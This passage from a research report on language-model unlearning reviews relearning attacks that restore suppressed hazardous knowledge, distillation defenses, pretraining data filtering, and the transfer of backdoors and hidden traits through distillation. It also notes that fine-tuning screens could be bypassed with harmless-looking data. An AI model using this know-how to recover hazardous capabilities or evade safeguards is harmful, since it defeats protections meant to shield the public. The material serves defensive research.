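A test with the *Harry Potter* books is more convincing because it looks for one specific name. Hu, Fu and colleagues had a Llama-2 model unlearn text from and about the series, then retrained it on part of the same text, leaving out every sentence that mentioned Hermione Granger. The model began giving her name in its answers again. The success rate was above 70% after light unlearning and lower after more extensive unlearning.

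Researchers used lists of first names to study how suppressed knowledge returns. They trained a model on lists in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then had it unlearn them until it never wrote the pair. When they retrained it on the same lists, each cut off after "Anthony", the model became more likely to write "Mark" after "Anthony", although "Mark" never appeared in the retraining data. When the original data repeated the pair seven times, the model produced it in all 100 tests after 17 steps of retraining. It produced the pair in 23 tests when the data had three repetitions, and in none when it had one. Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name but left the association between them, so raising the probability of one also raised that of the other.

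### Other subjects and ordinary conversations

According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on other school subjects, such as chemistry, could bring back unlearned answers to business questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. If the model had unlearned chemistry as well as business, as in Deeb and Roger's usual method, the retraining may have reversed a change that affected both subjects. Training on chemistry that the model had never unlearned might not have the same effect.

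Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, retrained a model on even less related material. The model, a version of Llama-2, had memorised BBC news articles and then unlearned some of them. The new material was 300,000 of the machine-written Magpie conversations described earlier, which were unlikely to cover the same news. The last column of the table below is for a model that never trained on the forgotten articles. The MMLU scores are percentages of correct answers, and the other scores measure overlap with the correct text.

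| Test | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After chat data | Never saw the articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the forgotten articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 | 33.1 |
| Continuing them word for word | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 21.8 |
| Questions about other articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 | not measured |

R was 75% for questions about the forgotten articles, but only 5% for reciting them. The score of 58.1 is far above the 33.1 in the last column, which is for a model that never saw the articles. This is strong evidence that the facts had stayed in the parameters. The MMLU scores suggest that the facts came back because unlearning had damaged the model's general ability to answer questions and the chat data repaired it.

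Xu, Yue and colleagues also retrained their damaged Yi-6B model on general text unrelated to the abstracts and code. They varied the amount of retraining data, which the table gives as a percentage of the forgotten dataset's size. The other columns give accuracy on the forgotten material.

| Amount of data | Retrained on the forgotten material | Retrained on text it was meant to keep | Retrained on unrelated text |
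|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

With the full amount of unrelated text, R was 83%, about the same as for the WMDP questions. But there is no score for a model that never trained on the forgotten abstracts and code. Such a model might do fairly well, since research abstracts resemble one another and so do computer programs, so some of the 65.7% probably comes from ordinary competence with language. Consistent with this, small amounts of unrelated text did almost nothing, while a small amount of the forgotten material restored most of the lost accuracy.

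### Meaningless filler

BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), tests unlearned models by retraining them on data at three levels of relevance. The least relevant data is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless mock Latin used as placeholder text. The score is the share of the original model's answer that the tested model reproduces in the same order, so the original model would score 1.

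| Forgotten subject | Unlearning method | After unlearning | After filler | After closely related text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.292 | 0.491 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.492 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.300 | 0.422 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.310 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.080 | 0.146 | 0.261 |
| WMDP | SCRUB | 0.212 | 0.242 | 0.283 |
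| Famous people | Gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.158 | 0.286 |
| Famous people | NPO | 0.109 | 0.096 | 0.247 |
| Famous people | SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.255 | 0.326 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues write that retraining improved the score in every case, but filler lowered all three scores for famous people. Filler helped most with SCRUB on *Harry Potter*, where R was 14%. In the other cases where it helped, R was 7% or less. A score of 1 is hard to reach, because a model that has regained all its knowledge might still word its answers differently. Even so, closely related text did better than filler in all nine cases.

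The experiment with first names gave a similar result. Retraining on gibberish brought back "Anthony Mark" in 9% of tests. Lists of women's names brought it back in 20%, and English text ending in "Anthony" did so in every test.

### Why unrelated text sometimes fails

The unlearning method seems to explain part of the disagreement. Xu, Yue and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the forgotten text less likely, and a more targeted method. The targeted method mainly changes the parameters with the most influence on the forgotten material, and trains on other text to preserve the model's remaining knowledge. The researchers then retrained the models on unrelated text.

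| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unrelated text | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | 78.9% | 0% | 65.7% | 83% |
| Yi-6B, targeted | 78.9% | 27.8% | 31.5% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, targeted | 78.3% | 48.5% | 53.2% | 16% |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted | 76.4% | 42.6% | 49.8% | 21% |

The targeted method did much less damage to other knowledge. Yi-6B's accuracy on text it was meant to keep fell from 65.5% to 51.4%, whereas gradient ascent nearly wiped it out. Training on unrelated text may have restored so little because there was less general damage to repair. That would also fit Klochkov's result, where general knowledge and the forgotten news came back together. The targeted models still lost some accuracy on other text, and two of them kept more than half of their original accuracy on the material they were meant to forget.

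Stronger unlearning can also make knowledge harder to recover, but sometimes only because it ruins the whole model. When Xu, Yue and colleagues used gradient ascent with a learning rate five times higher, even retraining on the forgotten material brought accuracy back to only 2.1%, and accuracy on other text was 1.8%.

One proposal is to predict recovery from how far unlearning has moved the model's average internal activations. This worked for gradient ascent at different learning rates but works less well across methods. The distance was 31.7 for the Yi-6B model that recovered and 26.0 for the targeted one that mostly didn't. Retraining on unrelated text reduced these distances to 9.1 and 24.6. The direction of the change, or which parameters it affects, may therefore matter as much as its size.

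The choice of unrelated text can also make a test too easy to pass. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had Zephyr-7B unlearn WMDP subjects by pushing its internal representations of hazardous text in a fixed direction while keeping its representations of Wikipedia text close to the originals. WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, but MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

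Dang, Nguyen and colleagues used text from the same Wikipedia collection for their recovery attacks. A model that already handles Wikipedia text normally would probably change little when trained on more of it, so failing to recover the knowledge this way wouldn't show that it was gone. They say that their method may not erase knowledge, and that retraining or targeted attacks can bring it back.

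The kind of knowledge probably also matters. In Klochkov's experiment, the same chat data restored answers about the news but hardly any of the exact wording. To reproduce a passage exactly, the model has to get a long series of tokens right, while answering a factual question may take only a name or a number.

### Sentence structure or subject

Related text may work better than filler because it shares a subject with the forgotten material, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue that sentence structure matters more. They point out that BLUR's retraining sets differ in size, so a single pass through a larger set updates the model more times. They repeated the comparison with an equal number of training steps and took the best score from each run. Much of the advantage of related text disappeared, and for *Harry Potter*, filler did about as well. However, taking the best score may have helped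 filler, because a score that varies randomly during a run will sometimes be high by chance.

To compare sentences, they use the Levenshtein distance d, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into another. The similarity of strings s₁ and s₂ is

1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where |s| is the length of s. Take the sentence "Ann was born in Rome", which has 20 characters. Turning it into "Ian was born in Oslo" takes 6 changes, so the similarity is 0.70. Turning it into "Ann lives in Rome" takes 8, so the similarity is 0.60, although this sentence is about the same person and city.

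Their main experiment uses TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. A model learned all the answers and then unlearned those about ten authors. The test questions were about the full names of authors in this group. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of authors the model had not unlearned. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

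With all three unlearning methods, training on name questions about other authors brought back more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the name questions recovered the names within a few steps, while training on questions about the same authors recovered none.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues explain this by noting that unlearning suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more than the names themselves. Retraining on answers with the same phrasing restored the phrases, and the names came back with them. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 steps of unlearning.

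This is good evidence that subject alone doesn't determine which knowledge returns. It is weaker evidence that sentence structure matters, because the more effective set also gave the model practice at the same task, naming an author from a description. Structure also explains the BLUR results less clearly, since the average similarities there only range from 0.18 to 0.23. If structure does matter, a fine-tuning service could screen uploaded files for dangerous subjects and still accept harmless questions that restore suppressed knowledge because their form matches the forgotten ones.

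### How the parameters move

Unrelated training might bring knowledge back by chance, if unlearning changed the model so little that almost any disturbance could undo it. It might also push the parameters back towards their old values, because the forgotten knowledge shares parameters with knowledge the new training uses. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, tested both explanations in networks small enough to read directly.

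Each network had two layers and learned a logical rule. For example, it might have to answer "yes" if inputs 3, 6, 10 and 11 were all on, or if all the inputs in another group were on. Each group represented one piece of knowledge and was visible as a pattern in the first layer's weights. The researchers erased one group and then trained the network only on the others.

They compared two changes in the weights for each group. One, d₀, leads from the erased network back to the original. The other, d, leads from the erased network to the retrained one. The share of the retraining change that lies along the line of the erasure is

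|d · d₀| / (‖d‖ ‖d₀‖)

With four weights, random movement would give an average of about 0.42. The erased group averaged 0.99 or higher, which is strong evidence that the movement was not random.

The share doesn't show that retraining reversed most of the erasure. If d₀ is (3, 4) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the share is 1, but retraining has undone only a fifth of the change. The share would also be 1 if the weights had moved the same distance in the opposite direction. The return of the erased knowledge suggests that they moved back, and a small movement may have been enough to make the network recognise the group again.

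How often the erased knowledge returned depended on the erasing method. The researchers counted a group as recovered when the network recognised it in at least 80% of cases, and allowed up to 60 passes through the data. After gradient ascent, unrelated training recovered the erased group in 46% of runs. After a second method, which subtracts the change in weights produced by training on the unwanted group, it did so in 83% of runs. Both methods left the original pattern of weights almost intact.

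The third method trained a new network to imitate the original on data that left out the unwanted group. The new network's weights did not resemble the original pattern for that group, and training on unrelated material never recovered it. Training on all the groups together, including the missing one, didn't recover it within 60 passes either. Training on the missing group alone recovered it in a median of 17 passes, compared with 7 after gradient ascent.

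## Whether a student inherits what its teacher was made to forget

In those small networks, the only erasure that survived retraining came from training a new network to imitate the old one. Lee and colleagues tried something similar with language models, suppressing a capability in a teacher and then distilling that teacher into a randomly initialized student. The student relearned the capability much more slowly than the teacher did. Subliminal learning seems to conflict with this result, because there a student picks up a trait from outputs that don't show it.

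### Three ways to suppress a capability

An unlearning method usually uses two sets of examples. The forget set covers the unwanted capability, and the retain set covers the capabilities the model should keep. Lee and colleagues compared three methods, each of which trains on the sum of a loss for the forget set and a loss for the retain set.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, reverses ordinary training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set:

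L = −L_forget + L_retain

Both terms are the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.001 on the forget set, L_forget rises from about 0.69 to 6.9, which counts as an improvement under GradDiff's objective, and L_forget can keep rising without limit.

MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, tries to make the model equally unsure about every token:

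L = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform is a KL divergence that reaches zero when the model gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability. MaxEnt therefore has a natural stopping point, unlike GradDiff.

RMU changes the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, its loss is

L = ‖h(x_f) − cu‖² + ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h gives the activations at chosen layers of the model during unlearning, and h₀ gives those of the original model. The first term pushes the activations for a forget example x_f towards a random direction u, with strength c. The second keeps the activations for a retain example x_r close to the originals.

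Lee and colleagues tried each method at eight learning rates on a small model that had learned English and Korean, with Korean as the forget set. The table gives the model's loss on new text in each language.

| Method | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| GradDiff | 4.99 to 5.08 | 30.6 to 35.1 |
| MaxEnt | 4.94 to 4.99 | 11.3 to 12.4 |
| RMU | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.3 to 11.3 |

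The model's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a loss of about 12.5. MaxEnt's loss was very close to that. GradDiff's was far higher, with the model giving the correct Korean token a typical probability of less than one in a trillion. RMU did the most damage to English.

The unlearning method also affects how easily a model relearns. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that GradDiff and related methods generally resisted retraining on the forgotten subject better than RMU. They also tended to make the model forget too much, which was clearer when the model wrote its own answers than when it took multiple-choice tests.

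### A near-perfect imitation that still relearned quickly

Unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues call such a model an oracle, and they trained oracles to find out what would happen if unlearning fully succeeded.

For the language test, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The oracle had the same design but trained only on the English. For the arithmetic test, a 300-million-parameter model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, along with ordinary English. Some problems were equations and others were short stories, for instance about sharing cookies among students. The oracle trained on extra English in place of the multiplication and division.

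The researchers then trained the full model to match the oracle's probabilities, on Korean text as well as English, until the KL divergence was close to zero. This is the model described near the start of the report, which relearned the unwanted material much faster than the oracle learned it. They also trained a second student, with random starting parameters, on the same outputs. It matched the oracle about as well but learned Korean and multiplication about as slowly as the oracle did.

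The relearning test was demanding. It used 500 steps of training on the forgotten material, about 8 million tokens in the Korean case. The researchers repeated it at ten learning rates and used the best result for the attacker at each point.

The two students started from different parameters but behaved almost identically before the attack, so a test of their outputs would probably not have distinguished them. This is strong evidence that a model, at least one of this size, can have a capability that its outputs don't reveal. But these models were weak. An English loss of 4.94 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 1 in 140.

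### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who wants to remove a capability usually has no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore applied an unlearning method (GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU) to a model, then distilled that model into a randomly initialized student.

The student trained on the original text, including plenty of Korean, so this distillation was not data-free. It learned from the teacher's probabilities at each token, but these contained almost no useful information about which Korean word should come next.

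The distilled student relearned more slowly than its teacher with all three methods in both tests, and in some cases it was nearly as slow as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU on the arithmetic test, where the teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division right. The MaxEnt teacher scored 80% and 1.3% on the same tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance depends on how well the initial unlearning separates the skills to be kept from those to be forgotten.

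Poor separation matters because soft labels can carry information about examples the student never sees. The missing-3s experiment showed this with images, and Behrens and Zdeborová found it in a GPT-2 model that had memorised random pairings of token sequences and classes. The same effect may explain a failure of the unlearning method that the researchers described in an online discussion of their work. They made a small model forget how to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it, but the student still relearned the skill easily.

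Korean is a convenient subject to remove because English sentences rarely need Korean words. Trees come up in stories about gardens, birds and picnics, so what a teacher has learned about them can show up in many of its outputs. Hazardous biology is probably more like trees than like Korean, because it shares most of its vocabulary and many of its facts with ordinary biology.

The method's main attraction is that it needs few labels. A developer who filters a training set has to decide which documents are dangerous. In the Korean test, unlearning used labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pre-training data, and distillation needed no labels.

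### Damaging the model instead of starting again

Training a student from random parameters costs a great deal. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

θ_student = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the teacher's parameters after unlearning, and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient α runs from 0 to 1, and β sets the size of the noise. Suppose one parameter is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.5. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the parameter becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.5), or 0.29. Most of the change comes from shrinking the parameter. When α and β are both 1, the student starts as a newly initialised network, with nothing left of the teacher's parameters.

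The damaged copy then trains on the teacher's probabilities until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once. A higher α destroys more of the hidden capability but also more of what the developer wants to keep, so the repair takes longer.

To measure the benefit, the researchers compared performance on the forgotten material after a relearning attack:

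robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

If an attacker can bring the unlearned model back to 80% accuracy, a model trained on filtered data to 40%, and the UNDO model to 60%, the UNDO model's robustness is 0.5. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the amount of compute used, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before it made a meaningful difference. The size of the noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the parameters without adding noise could also work.

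At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the compute. That figure is based on training steps and excludes the compute needed to run the teacher at each step. It also assumes that the developer has already trained the original model, so a developer who can filter the data before that first training run doesn't need UNDO.

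Other methods designed to resist relearning did well at first in these tests but lost much of their advantage after 500 steps of attack. UNDO's resistance lasted longer. The evidence for UNDO is weaker in a more realistic test, where Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion parameters, using the biology and cyber questions in WMDP. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration but lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points. Other methods balanced resistance to attacks and general knowledge about as well.

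The researchers couldn't repair the larger model after heavy damage. After damage and repair, its MMLU score fell from 55% to 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35 and 25%, the level of guessing, with α = 0.6. They blame a lack of training, since they distilled on 300 million tokens and Google had trained the original on 2 trillion. In the Korean test, α = 0.6 required about 35% of the pre-training data. For Gemma, that would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that α = 0.6 works on a model of this kind.

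Damaging every parameter may also be unnecessary. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the distance unlearning moves a model's parameters predicts its resistance less reliably than whether unlearning changes the parameters that matter for the forgotten material and spares the rest. *RepSelect* (2026) describes a targeted method that keeps MMLU scores within 1 to 2% of the original model's. After a relearning attack, the method's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was still 4 to 40 times as large as the best competing method's.

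That result counts against the view in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that robust unlearning that takes little compute may be an incoherent goal, but some of the reductions are small. On a dataset about animal abuse, *RepSelect* lowered the probability of each token by 13%. At that rate, a 50-token answer keeps about 0.1% of its original probability, but a one-token answer keeps 87%, and a dangerous fact can be as short as a single name or number.

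### Why subliminal learning seems to contradict this

Lee and colleagues' results are compatible with subliminal learning because the experiments differ in two important ways, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Does the teacher still show the trait or skill? | Student's starting point | What the student trains on | Does it pass to the student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearn, then distil | No | Random parameters | The original training text | Mostly not |
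| Owl preference | Yes | The teacher's base model | Number lists | Yes |
| Random function | Yes | The teacher's base model | Word lists and everyday answers | Partly |
| Not yet tested | No | The teacher's base model | Unrelated text | Unknown |

Lee's essay attributes the difference to the starting point. The exceptions described earlier suggest that this can't be a general rule, and *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) shows that subliminal learning doesn't need closely matched starting parameters.

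The other difference is that Cloud and colleagues' teacher would readily have named owls if someone had asked. The theorem about subliminal learning doesn't settle what happens when later training has suppressed the trait. In the linear model used earlier, let A be the change in the teacher's weights from learning a skill, and B the change from suppressing it. The student moves towards the sum of the two, so the product of its step with A is

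s·A = η [(A + B)·x] (A·x)

Without B, this would be a square and could never be negative. With B, it can have either sign.

For example, suppose the input that calls for the skill is (1, 1), and learning the skill changes the teacher's weights by A = (2, 1). This raises the output on that input by 3. Adding B = (0, −3) returns the output to its old value, so the teacher no longer shows the skill. A student then trains only on the unrelated input (1, 0), where the teacher's output is still 2 higher than the base model's. The student's weights change by (2, 0), which raises its output on the skill's input by 2, or two thirds of the teacher's original gain.

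If B = (−3, 0) instead, the skill is equally hidden in the teacher, but the student's weights change by (−1, 0), away from the skill. The outcome depends on which parameters the suppression changed. Unlearned models often relearn quickly, which suggests that suppression leaves much of A in place, but that alone doesn't determine what a student would learn from the teacher's outputs on unrelated text.

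### The experiment that would decide

The missing test would start by training a teacher model on a skill it can't have learned before, such as the random function that Dubiński and colleagues used. The researchers would then suppress the skill until the teacher did no better than chance, and retrain a spare copy to check that the skill returned quickly. With the skill still suppressed, the teacher would generate text unrelated to the function, and a student from the same base model would train only on that text.

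A second student would need a teacher that had gone through the same suppression without ever learning the function. Testing whether the two students can perform the function wouldn't be enough, because the first might have inherited both the skill and its suppression. The researchers would also have to retrain both on a few examples of the function and compare how fast they learned it.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a student inherits a skill its teacher was made to forget. Dubiński and colleagues did half of the experiment, but they never suppressed the skill in their teacher. Several other experiments come close.

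Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The students learned from the teachers' responses to Dolly, a public collection of everyday instructions, and saw no examples of this backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused requests with the most effective trigger.

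| Teacher | Student | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-4B | Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The students learned a behaviour from the teacher's probabilities even though it was absent from the teacher's ordinary answers. However, the trigger consisted of words common in Dolly, such as "name" and "many", so the students had trained on those words. When they trained on probabilities for number lists instead, they refused only 2.0% to 9.0% of the time. A suppressed skill might therefore be hard to pass on through wholly unrelated text, even with the probabilities. But these teachers still refused whenever the trigger appeared, whereas a successfully unlearned model doesn't show its skill on any ordinary prompt.

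Mansurov and colleagues also tested knowledge that had not been hidden in the teacher. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the training questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had it write number lists. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned from those lists and scored 56.3% on the test questions. It scored 47.4% after learning from the lists of a teacher without the science training, and 50.0% before training on any lists. The two models differ in size, so they can't have started from identical parameters. That makes the result more encouraging for copiers than Dubiński and colleagues' failed attempt to pass letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron. But the student may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without learning any science. The two Gemma students gained almost nothing on the same test.

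In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found that students trained on the ordinary answers of secret-keeping models disclosed the secret more often than their teachers did. Secrets may therefore pass to students more easily than the habit of keeping them. The backdoor that lost its trigger in *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning* fits the same pattern, though both results concern behaviour rather than skill.

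A student can also inherit something without showing it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) passed a preference for owls down chains of ten students. Each student was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on number lists from the model before it. When asked to choose an animal, the first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%.

When the researchers removed the model's default system prompt, the tenth student in each chain never mentioned owls. But on all 20 test questions, these students' internal activations were still shifted in the direction that the owl-loving teachers' training had produced. Adding the shift from one of these students to the original model's activations made that model mention owls, even without the system prompt. The researchers had picked two of the three chains because their teachers wrote usable number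 lists, so the rates may not be typical. The students also wrote their lists with the default system prompt, under which they still showed the preference, so the chains don't show whether a teacher that doesn't mention owls can pass anything on.

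## Whether leaving a dataset out of training keeps a capability out of reach

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the unwanted subject, whereas filtering the training data is meant to keep a model from learning it at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtering works by training language models from scratch with and without the unwanted text.

### Removing one subject from the training text

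Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. The filter targeted text related to biological weapons, and the researchers tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP.

The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from research papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents then determines which of the rest to reject. Because a simple word search handles most of the text, building and running the whole pipeline added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model.

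The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms on the word list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first round of training and 9.36% in the second. In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. Adding the classifier in the second round reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

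The table compares three filtered models with the unfiltered one. In the "one at a time" column, the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% in both WMDP columns.

| Filter in first round | Filter in second round | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, one at a time | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
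| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability. It removed nearly all of their advantage over guessing when they rated answers one at a time, but they kept at least half of it on multiple choice. Some of what remained probably reflects test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. But the researchers had already dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, so some of it may also be real knowledge learned from ordinary biology.

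O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on papers about the excluded subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison did. Training on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' WMDP scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. Unlike the filtered models, some of the unlearned models described earlier recovered forgotten knowledge after training on unrelated text.

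The researchers tested whether the filtered models could use missing knowledge supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read a scientific paper and apply it. Circuit breaking did impair that ability, so the two methods complement each other.

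These results come from fairly weak models. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and didn't turn them into chatbots. Even Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open-weight model, was trained on nearly four times as many tokens. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing material from the remaining data, and tests at this scale can't rule that out.

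The explanation for the resistance is also disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that missing information doesn't by itself guarantee slow relearning, and that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may have another cause.

### Filtering words, and adding suppression

Rathi and Radford tested their method of filtering individual tokens on models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

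They tried two versions. In one, the model could read the medical tokens but didn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens, so the model never saw them. To measure the effect, they compared amounts of computation:

slowdown = C / C₀

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with placeholders. The model trained with placeholders therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

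A filtered model might be harder to control if it can't recognise the questions it ought to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that a model can easily learn to tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. The model trained with placeholders was less able to distinguish one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily allow some medical topics and block others.

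The advantage over unlearning was less consistent. The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. The model with placeholders needed 13 times as much of this training as a model unlearned with RMU. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a far smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*.

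In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine, and combined filtering with suppression. They removed the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. For models with about a billion parameters, the table shows how many tokens of medical papers each one needed to catch up with an unfiltered model.

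| Treatment | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression increased the amount needed about 20-fold. Its advantage grew with model size, from about threefold in the smallest model. Suppression made the model only slightly worse at predicting general text, but the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

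A hundred thousand tokens is about 75,000 words, the length of a short novel, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted training on hundreds of millions of tokens. But the tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how such papers are written, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's models had also trained on only about 20 billion tokens, so the unfiltered model they had to match probably didn't know much medicine either. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much text it would take to teach a large, modern model a hazardous subject.

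### What developers say they remove

Several leading developers said in 2025 that they filtered harmful material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a researcher behind the study, who called the companies "incredibly secretive" and gave competition and copyright as reasons.

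OpenAI says it filtered the training data of gpt-oss, its open-weight models, especially for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge", reusing its filters from GPT-4o. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), it also cut several biology datasets by about half. For GPT-5.6, a later commercial model, OpenAI mentions safety classifiers that reduce "harmful or sensitive content", giving sexual material as its example. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes removing duplicates, personal data and content unsuitable for workplaces, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future filtering.

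In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while tests of general knowledge, science and code showed no significant loss. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers didn't test whether further training would reverse the drop.

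Their results also show that it is hard to tell in advance whether a filter will work. They tested several classifiers on machine-written examples of harmful and harmless documents, and the most accurate was a large language model with written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model did slightly better on WMDP than a model trained on unfiltered data. They think this happened because the real documents differed too much from the machine-written examples.

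An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse later explained in an online post why the company had decided not to rely on filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of training data. Removing only very specific information had little effect on what the models could do, and making a difference would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models learn to do their own research with search tools.

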